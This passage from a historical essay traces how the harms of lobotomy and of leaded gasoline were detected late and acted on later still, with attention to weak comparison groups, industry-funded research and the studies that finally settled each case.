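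Counts of the operation vary in quality. One survey found 10,706 lobotomies in the United States up to August 1949, and Freeman put the total at more than 18,000 by 1951. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026), an essay on Valenstein's history, estimates the American total at around 50,000, about 10,000 of them transorbital. British doctors had performed about 350 operations by 1943 and 1,000 by the end of 1944. England and Wales had around 1,100 a year from 1948 to 1954, according to *Neurosurgery for mental disorder past and present*, and *Family influence and psychiatric care* gives a total of more than 10,000 patients there between 1942 and 1954. The operation also peaked in Scandinavia around 1950.

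In 1948 Freeman organized the first international conference on psychosurgery, in Lisbon, with Moniz presiding. Moniz won the Nobel Prize in 1949. That year, American researchers published the first results of the Columbia-Greystone project, an early attempt to compare patients who had surgery with patients who had not.

### Why visible harm did not count as failure

Doctors knew that the operation changed people. In 1946 Strom-Olsen, at Runwell Hospital in England, listed selfishness, apathy, irritability, childishness, tactlessness and loss of a sense of responsibility among the effects. The following year Rylander warned that patients could seem normal in an examination but behave quite differently from before in certain situations. When he asked them about unpleasant changes, they always said there were none. The operation had impaired the patients' ability to notice its effects, so their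 satisfaction was poor evidence.

Many doctors recorded such damage and still called the result a success. *Clinical and EEG Investigation of Prefrontal Lobotomy Patients* reports that 21 of 23 patients at St. Elizabeths Hospital benefited, although only nine left the hospital. Its summary also states that "an organic syndrome was substituted for the psychosis," meaning that signs of brain damage had replaced the mental illness.

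How much harm doctors reported also depended on who assessed the patients. *Evaluation of Immediate and Late Results of Prefrontal Lobotomy in 600 Cases* covers patients who all had the same surgeon and were followed throughout by the same psychiatrists. These doctors considered about 1% of the patients worse after surgery and did not regard personality change as a practical problem. Maurice Partridge, who followed another group for one and a half to three years, found some impairment of personality in practically every patient. The patients themselves probably did not differ that much. But *Results of Leucotomy*, a review of Partridge's work, concluded that the benefits generally justified the impairment, because nearly all the patients had been severely ill and incapacitated for a long time.

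Conditions in the hospitals made almost any improvement welcome. In 1948 the American Psychiatric Association estimated that mental hospitals were more than 50% over capacity, and its inspectors found 29 with no psychiatrist. A patient who stopped attacking people was easier to nurse and might be able to go home, which saved taxpayers money. Discharge and quietness therefore became the usual measures of success, even though a quiet patient might simply have lost initiative. In a British government survey of 1,000 operations, published in 1947, about 35% of patients had gone home recovered or improved. Another 32% were "improved" but still in the hospital, 25% were unchanged and 1% were worse.

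Without a comparison group, nobody could say how many of the patients who went home after a lobotomy would have gone home without one. Robin collected studies from just before the operation became common. In one, half of 626 psychotic patients recovered or improved without special treatment. In a review of nearly 4,000 published cases of schizophrenia, about 26% left the hospital.

*The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) gives the usual British criteria for surgery as failure of other treatment and a negligible chance of spontaneous improvement. Supporters could therefore argue that surgeons chose people with much worse prospects, but doctors were not good at identifying hopeless cases. The Columbia-Greystone researchers considered the outlook virtually hopeless for all 48 of their patients, yet four of the 24 who had no brain surgery went home within seven months.

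Surgery also brought attention to people whom hospitals had neglected for years. Nurses encouraged them, and their relatives expected them to get better. An experiment with insulin coma, another psychiatric treatment of the period, showed how doctors could mistake the effects of extra care for those of the treatment. Patients typically gained weight during the treatment, and doctors credited the insulin. Researchers then injected patients with salt water and told the staff it was a new kind of insulin that did not cause coma. The patients gained just as much weight, because the staff gave them the same special feeding.

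Short follow-up concealed some of the physical harm. In the 1947 survey, 3.3% of patients developed epilepsy. In an American series the figure was 7.8% after six months and 12.3% after two years. Robin followed 60 patients with schizophrenia for longer and found epilepsy in 18%. The operation killed about 2% of patients. A 1943 British report on 50 operations stated that no patient was worse afterward, although two had died.

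### Early critics and the Soviet ban

Several senior American neurologists had doubts in 1936, but some expressed them so mildly that their comments helped the operation's supporters. Adolf Meyer, the country's most respected psychiatrist, mentioned hesitations but added that the procedure might have more possibilities than were apparent, which colleagues took as encouragement. The Boston neuropsychiatrist Stanley Cobb would recommend surgery only for people over 60 with prolonged, agitated depression. In 1943 Heilbrunn and Hletko reported on ten patients with chronic schizophrenia in a paper whose title included the words "disappointing results."

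Opposition was more effective in the Soviet Union, where surgeons had used the operation since 1944. The psychiatrist Vasily Gilyarovsky had published an article on "so-called psychosurgery" in 1940, cited in *The iron curtain of medicine* (Kichli Borochovsky, 2026). Soviet supporters defended lobotomy as a last resort that made patients more manageable and allowed some to return to work. According to *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017), by the historian Benjamin Zajicek, opponents gave more weight to the injury caused by the operation than to the change in behavior because they saw mental illness as a process involving the whole body.

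Soviet doctors disagreed about lobotomy on medical grounds, but politics decided the dispute. Lichterman (2006), in *Why was psychosurgery prohibited in the USSR?*, drew on the unpublished minutes of a meeting that the health ministry called after two provincial doctors attacked the operation in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper. Critics at the meeting compared the operation's results to the ideas of "American imperialists, who are looking for robots." On December 9, 1950, the ministry banned lobotomy because it contradicted the theories of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, which the party had made compulsory in psychiatry. Several prominent Jewish psychiatrists and neurosurgeons then lost their jobs on the pretext that they had performed lobotomies.

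In the translation that Robin quotes, the order also cited controlled checks and studies of late results as showing that lobotomy irreversibly damaged the brain and had no advantage over other treatments. Robin could find no details of these studies. The psychiatrist Heinz Lehmann, in *Perspectives in Psychosurgery*, attributed the ban mainly to poor results, but by Zajicek's and Lichterman's accounts, professional rivalry and the party's campaign against Western influence were at least as important. Although later research supported the ban, it is a weak example of correction by evidence because the same campaign could have suppressed a useful treatment.

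Soviet authorities banned lobotomy before a substitute was available. Soviet doctors first used the antipsychotic chlorpromazine in Moscow in 1954, and the authorities approved it in 1955, according to Zajicek (2019).

### What the controlled comparisons found

Freeman and Watts themselves had raised the importance of controlled studies in 1942. Researchers eventually made a number of comparisons, and Robin reviewed several before presenting his own.

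| Study | Operated patients | Comparison patients | Result (operated versus comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia-Greystone, first project | 24 | 24 from the same hospital | Out of the hospital after one year: 8 versus 3 |
| Friedman and colleagues, 1951 | 254 | 100 whose families refused surgery | Released: 37% versus 2% |
| West Virginia, one year | 228 | 202 whose families refused surgery | Out of the hospital: 85 versus 5 |
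| West Virginia, five years | 71 | 71 with schizophrenia | Able to leave the hospital: 22 versus 37 |
| Medina and colleagues, 1954 | 25 | 25 matched patients | Discharged: 1 versus 0; markedly improved: 44% versus 4% |
| Robin, late 1950s | 198 | 198 matched patients | Discharged and not readmitted: 42 versus 38 |

The most favorable results came from studies that compared operated patients with patients whose families had refused surgery. The two groups may have differed from the start. In *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* (Friedman and colleagues, 1951), they differed in sex, age, length of stay and several symptoms. In West Virginia, the two groups also received different care. The staff gave operated patients lectures on how to recover, held mass meetings with them and their relatives, and tried to send them home within two weeks. Of the 135 who went home, 50 relapsed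 within the year. When another researcher compared 71 operated West Virginia patients with a different unoperated group after five years, the unoperated patients did better. That comparison was biased against surgery, because the unoperated patients had been ill for less time.

The Columbia-Greystone researchers took more care. They gave the comparison patients an anesthetic and drew blood from them so that they also went through a procedure, and both groups received equally intensive rehabilitation. But the researchers did not assign patients at random. Ten people who were physically unfit for surgery automatically joined the comparison group, and in each of the other 14 pairs the researchers operated on the patient with the better outlook. Most of the operated patients had small areas of frontal cortex removed instead of a standard lobotomy. The groups were so small that the one-year result,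 eight patients against three, could easily have arisen by chance, and the study could neither establish a benefit nor rule one out. Researchers who later followed up these patients, along with others from another hospital, found that 18 of 97 operated patients and 5 of 44 others were out of the hospital after two to four years. They concluded that the groups did not differ in outcome.

Robin's study was much larger. He took every patient admitted to Runwell before the end of 1950 who had had the operation, and matched each with a patient of the same sex and similar age who had entered the hospital at about the same time and was still there on the day of the surgery. If he could not find an exact match, he preferred someone who had been there longer, which put the comparison group at a disadvantage. He followed both groups until the end of 1955, some patients for more than ten years.

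Lobotomy did not make discharge more likely, speed it up or prevent readmission. More of the operated patients with schizophrenia went home at first, but more of them also came back. Patients who stayed in the hospital moved to less restrictive wards at about the same rate whether or not they had had the operation. Robin also had nurses rate the behavior of patients with schizophrenia, and let them believe the ratings were for an unrelated project so that they would not favor either group. The nurses reported little difference between the operated and unoperated patients. Since Robin matched patients after the operations, he may have missed some way in which the operated patients were sicker. However, he compared the 60 pairs with schizophrenia on dozens of other points, such as work history, earlier treatment and behavior on admission, and found the two groups closely similar.

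The Toronto neurosurgeon Kenneth McKenzie changed his assessment of lobotomy after comparing patients who had the operation with patients who had not. In 1946 he and a colleague had reported on 27 patients who had surgery between 1941 and 1944 and counted only four as total failures, according to TVO, the Ontario broadcaster. In 1964 he and Kaczanowski published a five-year controlled study. Todkill (1999) describes its "unexpected finding" that discharge rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. McKenzie and Kaczanowski concluded that the operation produced no more remissions than expected without it.

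### The evidence that some patients improved

Lehmann, writing in the 1970s, admitted that doctors had operated on many people too hastily. He described the worst-affected patients as "caricatures of human beings" who were rude and incontinent, had seizures and sat for hours doing nothing. But he believed that doctors had wrongly withheld surgery from other patients, who remained ill and in distress. He recalled that a permanent operation had once seemed attractive because insulin coma and convulsive therapy often produced dramatic remissions, but more than half of the patients relapsed within two years and doctors could not prevent it.

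Some evidence supports Lehmann. Medina and colleagues found that operated patients improved much more within the hospital, although the same patients had become markedly worse at understanding a whole situation. In Partridge's follow-up, 54 of 85 patients with depression and related mood disorders recovered. *Prefrontal Lobotomy and Transorbital Leucotomy*, a study of 175 patients, stressed the high failure rate and frequent relapses but acknowledged that the benefits could be dramatic in individual cases.

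Freeman's follow-up of 3,000 patients, *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, has the most impressive figures. Five to ten years after prefrontal lobotomy, about 70% of patients with schizophrenia, 80% of those with mood disorders and 90% of those with neuroses were living outside the hospital. But the rate was twice as high among private patients as among state hospital patients, so money and family support may explain part of these results. Robin also noticed that Freeman's results did not show how many patients had been at home or at work before surgery.

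Mood disorders often improve without treatment, which makes recoveries like those in Partridge's group hard to interpret. When Robin compared 52 operated patients with mood disorders and 48 others, he found no significant difference. An average like that can hide large gains in a few patients and equally large losses in others. Some patients probably got relief from severe anxiety or depression, but doctors could not reliably identify them in advance or reverse the operation when they guessed wrong.

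### Why the operation declined

French chemists developed chlorpromazine in 1950, and the psychiatrists Delay and Deniker found that it helped some psychotic patients. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1954. The drug calmed many patients whom doctors had considered for surgery. It was also cheaper than lobotomy, and doctors could stop giving it if it did not help. British surgeons performed lobotomies at a high rate until 1954, but the operation declined abruptly in the United States and elsewhere from the mid-1950s. Astral Codex Ten concludes that lobotomy ended because the drug outcompeted it, without any major reckoning among doctors.

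The dates fit that explanation better than the idea that accumulating evidence stopped the operation. Robin's study and McKenzie's five-year comparison appeared after the decline had begun, and the earlier comparisons conflicted. Swayze (1995), in *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)*, found that short-term studies up to 1954, some of them controlled, supported the operation, while long-term controlled studies had mixed results. Evidence of personality damage did lead surgeons to try smaller cuts from the late 1940s onward, and by the 1960s British psychiatrists were citing it as the reason the standard operation had fallen out of favor.

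Changing views of consent and personality came later still. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin's attack on psychosurgery entered the US Congressional Record in February 1972, when surgeons were reviving brain operations for mental illness in more limited forms. That controversy may have restrained the revival, but it cannot explain a decline that began in the mid-1950s. Chlorpromazine is the best-supported explanation for the timing, although growing unease about the operation probably made doctors switch to the drug sooner.

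Most countries never banned lobotomy, so this case has no clear action lag. By about 1950 specialists widely recognized that lobotomy damaged personality, but good evidence that it did not help patients leave the hospital came only between the late 1950s and 1964. By then most doctors had already stopped performing it. In 1977 an American national commission endorsed continued, limited use of psychosurgery. Freeman never accepted that lobotomy had failed. He kept promoting it through the 1960s, and in 1972, the year he died, he published a retrospective that cited businessmen and professionals who had returned to work after surgery.

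## How proof of a slow, widespread harm was delayed: leaded gasoline

Scientists warned about leaded gasoline in 1922, before it went on sale, but the United States did not order a reduction for health reasons until the 1970s. Researchers gradually lost the ability to compare exposed people with unexposed ones, because once most cars burned the fuel, practically everyone absorbed some of the lead. By contrast, doctors could have compared lobotomy patients with similar people who had not had the operation, although few did so in time.

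### Engine knock and the choice of lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and ignites it with a spark. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of each gallon. But at high compression, the gasoline of the 1910s burned far too fast, causing a hammering called knock that could damage the engine. In the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), put the rate of burning during knock at 60 to 70 times the normal rate.

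On December 9, 1921, Kettering's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyllead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock. The division's head, Thomas Midgley, had already had good results with other additives, but lead was cheaper, at about a penny per gallon treated, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture 20% of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive, and the chemical company DuPont, a part-owner of GM, helped make it. The partners called the product "ethyl" and kept the word "lead" out of its advertising.

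The best-known alternative was ethyl alcohol, which stopped knock when it made up 10 to 20% of the fuel. In October 1921, Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30% alcohol. He told the engineers that alcohol burned cleanly and had "tremendous advantages" (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume). In April 1925, when the company had tetraethyllead to sell, he told chemists that it was the only material known to science that would stop knock.

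That was untrue, but an alternative may not have been able to supply the whole country as cheaply. Midgley had estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company reported a production cost of 10 to 20 cents. According to Standard Oil's own figures, blends of gasoline with benzol, a coal product, made up 70% of the motor fuel used in Baltimore in 1923. Midgley thought benzol could meet only about a fifth of national demand, and its main ingredient, benzene, turned out to cause cancer.

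### The warnings of 1922 and the deaths of 1924

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health." He expected lead oxide dust from exhaust to stay close to the ground on busy streets. His letter counts as a first warning because he wrote it four months before leaded gasoline first went on sale and described how the public would be exposed.

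The surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, wrote to GM's chairman, Pierre du Pont, that lead poisoning often resulted from tiny daily amounts that built up in the body. Midgley replied that GM had given the question "very serious consideration," although it had collected no experimental data. He still predicted that lead would be undetectable on the average street. Sales began at a Dayton filling station on February 1, 1923.

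GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. Under the agreement, the Ethyl Corporation could comment on and approve the bureau's drafts, and the bureau's staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had turned down an offer from GM to study the compound because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

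In October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's new tetraethyllead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within a week, and about 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. Men had also died at the Dayton laboratory and at a DuPont plant, which workers called "the house of butterflies" because so many of them saw imaginary insects. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths in all and more than 300 men who became psychotic. Company officials blamed the workers' carelessness, but DuPont engineers who visited Bayway in September had found its safety precautions "grossly inadequate."

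The Bureau of Mines published its reassuring results within days of the deaths. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading specialist in occupational disease, pointed out that the researchers had ventilated the animals' cages well and had not let lead dust build up the way it would in a street or garage.

The deaths proved that the concentrated compound could kill, but not what it would do to motorists and pedestrians once diluted in gasoline. Some early warnings confused the two dangers. Henderson told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passersby. Kovarik explains in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that Henderson at first thought the public would be exposed to undiluted tetraethyllead, when it was actually diluted about a thousand to one. Several authorities, including New York City and Philadelphia, banned the fuel, and by May 1925 the Ethyl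 Corporation had suspended sales while it waited for a federal opinion.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming invited industry, scientists, health officials and labor representatives to Washington on May 20, 1925. He told them at the start that federal law gave him no power to restrict tetraethyllead. He could only investigate and advise the states.

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make a gallon of gasoline go perhaps 50% further at a time when many people expected oil to run out. He argued that the companies could not in good conscience give it up because of fears, and would stop only if someone proved it dangerous. He considered its record in actual use perfect.

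Several officials supported him with reports. In Detroit, health officials had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fluid or the fuel for an average of 11 months and found no poisoning. A naval officer had flown for ten hours with exhaust blowing into his face and felt well afterward. Emery Hayhurst, who represented the Ohio health department, had written to health commissioners in 13 cities, and the 11 who replied knew of no illness from the fuel. He granted that lead might accumulate too slowly to have shown its effects, but he thought 27 months of sales and wide publicity should have revealed at least some poisonings, especially in people unusually sensitive to lead.

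Hamilton replied that lead was a slow, cumulative poison that did not usually produce striking symptoms. Henderson doubted that one good physician in a thousand would recognize a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. He recalled that hat makers in Danbury, Connecticut, had shaken too badly from mercury poisoning to lift a glass of water, but ordinary doctors had not identified the cause. David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long clinical experience with lead poisoning, added that for every worker with recognizable poisoning, many more had anemia, digestive trouble or vague ill health. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau noted that the companies had reported medical examinations of only 30 men, although at least 30,000 were handling the fuel.

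Hayhurst's evidence was therefore weak, because a lack of reports was almost as likely if the fuel was slowly harming people as if it was harmless. He also had a conflict of interest. Needleman and Gee report that few people knew he was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. A week before the conference, he had written privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but that he feared "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions."

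The critics wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling any more of it. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, asked that future experiments be done on animals before humans. Henderson showed that the manufacturers had had time to investigate. They had asked him in March 1922 whether he would study the compound, but dropped the matter when he and others insisted on independence.

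Hamilton asked the chemists to find a substitute. She said that British aircraft makers had replaced a poisonous solvent during the war after 12 deaths, even though they urgently needed planes. But the participants barely discussed substitutes. A New York newspaper reported that the organizers had planned to hear from people with rival additives but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope. After one day, the participants left the question to a committee that Cumming would appoint.

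### The seven-month study

The committee, whose seven members included Edsall, worked from June 1925 to January 1926. It relied on a study of 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, including drivers, garage workers and filling station attendants. Some had damaged red blood cells, an early sign of lead absorption, but none had obvious lead poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "no good grounds" at present for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use.

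Its members wrote that they had studied few people for a short time, that conditions might become very different if the fuel came into wide use, and that even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause chronic disease. They asked for public money to continue the investigation and warned that it "must not be allowed to lapse." According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many of them privately considered the study "half baked."

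One of the calculations badly underestimated how much lead the public would breathe. A committee member based it on a test by the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory, which had found only 30% of the gasoline's lead in the exhaust and assumed that the rest stayed in the engine. Kovarik objects that an engine could store lead this way only at first. When independent researchers measured city air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had expected.

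The Public Health Service never carried out the follow-up. It recommended a limit of three cubic centimeters of tetraethyllead per gallon, which the company readily accepted, and sales resumed. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained lead. The committee's conclusion reasonably summarized seven months of evidence, but people continued to treat it as settling the effects of decades of exposure.

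### How lead came to look natural

The companies' principal scientist was Robert Kehoe, a young pathologist at the University of Cincinnati whom GM had consulted about its sick workers in Dayton. He then dominated the study of lead for four decades, and much of his case depended on his choice of comparison groups.

Kehoe told the 1925 conference that he had recruited men through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, to compare with men who worked with leaded gasoline. He had questioned the recruits carefully about past contact with lead, and the laboratory staff did not know which specimens came from which group. The staff found lead in the excreta of every man they had tested so far, which Kehoe admitted surprised him.

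His audience interpreted this differently. Howard Haggard of Yale thought such general exposure could come only from leaded gasoline, which was already widely sold in the city. Edsall thought that Kehoe had made a technical error or overlooked some contact with lead, and that the results were unusable. Haggard's explanation was too narrow, since people also absorbed lead from paint, pipes and the solder in food cans, but both men recognized that Kehoe's subjects had been exposed to lead.

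Kehoe concluded instead that lead was a natural part of the human body. He based this on finding lead in workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle tetraethyllead directly, although they breathed the same air as those who did. When critics objected, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry, and found lead there too. But the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Needleman writes that this was a well-known source of lead and that Kehoe dismissed it.

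A study understates the harm from lead when its comparison group has also been exposed. Suppose some illness affects 2% of people with almost no lead in their bodies, 4% of ordinary city residents and 5% of garage workers. A researcher who compares garage workers with city residents will calculate a relative risk of 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, which chance or a difference in diet could easily explain. The true figure, measured against people with almost no lead, is 5 ÷ 2, or 2.5. The researcher will also miss the doubling of illness among city residents, who are by far the largest group.

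Kehoe taught that people had always absorbed lead, that the body had ways of getting rid of it, that lead was harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured doses of lead for months or years to find the level at which symptoms appeared. He set it at 80 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, and doctors used these figures for decades. Because the figures were based on illness that a doctor could see, they could not rule out damage that a doctor would miss.

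Almost nobody could test the theory. The Public Health Service had no money for research on tetraethyllead, while the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and GM gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory at Kehoe's university. Kehoe directed the laboratory and was also Ethyl's medical director. Industry paid for nearly all studies of the additive until the 1960s. A Public Health Service official later called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for one small group to do all the work on a subject.

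The companies' influence extended beyond the laboratory. In 1930 a British government committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming and decided that leaded gasoline posed no risk even to traffic police. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission forbade competitors to criticize the fuel as dangerous. When the physician Randolph Byers found in 1943 that 20 children who had survived lead poisoning had behavior problems, the lead industry offered him research money. He refused it, the industry threatened to sue him, and he did not continue the work.

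Kehoe could delay proof without falsifying anything because he chose the questions and the comparison groups, and no one with different ideas had the money to test them. Part of the delay was technical. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that most laboratories could not measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s or early 1970s. But the companies also had no commercial reason to look for subtle harm.

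### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead contamination by accident. In the 1950s he was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the earth, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept getting into his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals to keep it out. From this work he calculated an age of about 4.5 billion years and became convinced that other scientists' measurements of "normal" lead were too high, because lead from their own laboratories had contaminated the samples.

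Patterson then looked for people and places that modern industry had not reached. He and his colleagues analyzed ancient mummies from sandy soil and tuna from deep in the Pacific. They also cut Greenland ice into datable slices, which gave them a record of atmospheric lead over time. Samples from the past provided the unexposed comparison group they had lacked, since every living population had been exposed.

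In 1965 Patterson argued in the *Archives of Environmental Health* that the lead levels doctors called normal were only typical. He wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Needleman estimated in 1998 that lead in human bodies had increased by a factor of 100, and he and Gee later put the factor at 600, both far too large to fit Kehoe's theory.

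Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and called him "woefully ignorant" of the field, but recommended publishing the paper so that others could demolish it. Patterson later said that visitors from the Ethyl Corporation had tried to buy him out with research money. He lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university pressed for his dismissal.

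Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee led by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that the public's intake of lead from air had changed since 1937. His figures for Cincinnati showed a decline, but that may be because his team took more of its early samples near factories. Patterson told the senators that human activity released millions of tons of lead a year, compared with about 10,000 tons from natural sources. He rejected the idea of a threshold below which lead is harmless, because organisms respond to a poison by degrees and classical lead poisoning is only the extreme case.

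Patterson had shown that everyone carried an unnatural amount of lead, but not that it was harmful. He suspected that the lead damaged the brain, but someone had to examine children to test this.

### The health rule and the catalytic converter

Before that evidence was available, regulators began removing lead for two separate reasons. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases. Carmakers planned to meet the requirement with catalytic converters, which use platinum to help break down pollutants, but lead ruins the platinum. The newly created EPA therefore ordered filling stations to provide unleaded gasoline for cars with converters. GM, which had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, now needed the lead removed.

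That rule protected the converters, but older cars could keep burning leaded fuel until they wore out. The EPA also wanted to reduce the lead in their fuel to protect health, and gave the job to two recent graduates, the physician Kenneth Bridbord and his colleague David Hanson. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) write that senior officials, expecting them to fail, left them alone. The two wanted a health rule partly in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead.

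Their first proposal, in February 1972, used an equation that linked lead in air to lead in blood. Critics objected that people also got lead from other sources, and the EPA agreed. Its second proposal concentrated on young children, who swallow dirt and dust. Soil near busy roads contained thousands of parts per million of lead, and research around a smelter in El Paso, Texas, had linked lead in soil and house dust to lead in blood. Bridbord and Hanson thought Patterson was probably right, but they did not rely on his results because those results could not show how much harm a given amount of lead in gasoline would do, and the industry had spent years attacking them.

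Many health officials opposed the rule. They knew that old lead paint caused the most severe poisonings and worried that a campaign against gasoline would take money and attention from housing. The federal health department said there was no firm evidence that lead in exhaust harmed the general public. The industry warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, and during the oil shortage of 1973 it advertised that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day. The EPA estimated 30,000 barrels a day. Only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule.

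The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a court order that forced the EPA to decide, and the agency issued the health rule on December 6, 1973. The rule was meant to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980. The Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers sued. A three-judge panel of a federal appeals court overturned the rule in January 1975, but the full court restored it on March 19, 1976, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

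The full court held that the Clean Air Act was a precautionary law, under which action "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm." It also held that the EPA could consider lead from gasoline together with lead from other sources. The ruling largely reversed Howard's 1925 position, which had let sales continue until someone proved that the fuel by itself was injuring the public.

It is hard to say whether protecting catalytic converters or protecting health was the more important reason for removing lead. The converter guaranteed that leaded gasoline would eventually disappear from American roads, and it gave carmakers a reason to abandon their former partners. But 40% of the gasoline sold in 1985 was still leaded. The health rule reduced exposure sooner and gave other countries a reason to act even if their cars had no converters.

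### Lead in children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, an American psychiatrist and pediatrician, found a better way to measure children's past exposure. Blood lead reflects fairly recent exposure, so a child who took in a lot of lead at the age of two may have an unremarkable blood test at seven. Teeth store lead as they grow. Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren, measured the lead in them and compared it with the children's intelligence, behavior and school performance. The researchers could compare children with more lead to those with less, so they did not need a group free of lead.

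In a study published in 1979, children with more lead in their teeth did worse in school and had IQs about five points lower, after differences such as family background were taken into account. The industry dismissed five points as trivial. A drop of that size matters in a large population, even if it may be trivial for one child, because it changes how many people have very low or very high scores. IQ tests are designed to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70 and another 2.3% score above 130. If the average falls to 95 and the spread stays the same, about 4.8% score below 70 and only 1% above 130.

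The main scientific objection was that exposure to lead is not random. Poor families are more likely to live in old housing beside busy roads, and poverty affects school performance in many other ways. Researchers working with the industry repeatedly pointed out that no observational study can adjust for every difference.

In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but an EPA advisory panel eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991 he faced an inquiry through the National Institutes of Health. According to Kovarik, a law firm that represented the Ethyl Corporation suggested the inquiry, which vindicated Needleman's methods and conclusions. Kovarik is a strong critic of the industry, and Needleman's writings are a major source for this history, so their descriptions of their opponents may be biased.

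The case against lead also rests on studies from other countries, which found effects similar to those in Needleman's study. A combined analysis of seven groups of children, published in 2005, associated an increase in blood lead from less than 1 to 10 micrograms per deciliter with a loss of about six IQ points. A further increase from 10 to 20 was associated with a smaller additional loss. The relationship between poverty and lead exposure can differ from place to place, so poverty is less likely to explain agreement among many studies than a single result.

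### The fall in blood lead

The industry also maintained that lead in the air contributed very little to lead in people. The removal of lead from gasoline tested this claim. From 1976 to 1980, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a government study of Americans' health, measured lead in blood. During those years, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by about 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

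Researchers could not find an unexposed group, but they could now compare the same population before and after a large change in exposure. Other sources of lead were also declining, especially the solder in food cans, so gasoline may not account for the whole drop in blood lead. But blood lead fell closely in step with the amount of lead used in gasoline, and studies on six continents later found the same strong correlation.

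Removing lead from gasoline also made subtler harm easier to detect. In the late 1970s, 78% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so researchers could hardly study what happened below that level. By the early 1990s, only 4.4% had that much. US authorities had meanwhile lowered the level they considered a concern in children from 60 micrograms in the 1960s to 10. Scientists now know of no safe level, according to the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

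It seems fair to say that the cause was established in the early 1980s, although some British experts remained unconvinced for longer. A British government committee reported in 1980 that it could reach no clear conclusion about whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence. Counting from about 1930, when leaded gasoline had become common in the United States, the detection lag was roughly 50 years. The action lag was negative by several years, because the first effective restrictions came in the 1970s, before the proof was complete. By then, the lack of proof had protected leaded gasoline for half a century.

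### The phase-out in other countries

West Germany limited lead in gasoline before the United States did. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for lead additives, moved more slowly. It ruled out unleaded gasoline in 1981 and reversed that decision in April 1983, half an hour after an official commission recommended the change. A well-funded campaign had made lead a public issue, and an election was near.

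Britain still needed its European partners to change a directive that prevented countries from requiring unleaded fuel. West Germany agreed because its forests were dying, partly from air pollution, and it wanted catalytic converters to clean up car exhaust. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the account of these events in Needleman and Gee's chapter, considers it pure chance that the concerns about lead and forests arose at the same time.

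| Place | Restriction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Limit of 0.4 grams of lead per liter | 1972 |
| West Germany | Limit of 0.15 grams per liter | 1976 |
| United States | Health-based reduction took effect | 1976 |
| United States | Limit of 0.1 grams per gallon (about 0.03 per liter) | January 1986 |
| Japan | First complete national ban | 1986 |
| United States | Ban on remaining sales for road vehicles | January 1996 |
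| European Union | Ban on most leaded gasoline | 2000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Last countries stopped using it | By 2006 |
| Algeria | Last sales in the world for road vehicles | July 2021 |

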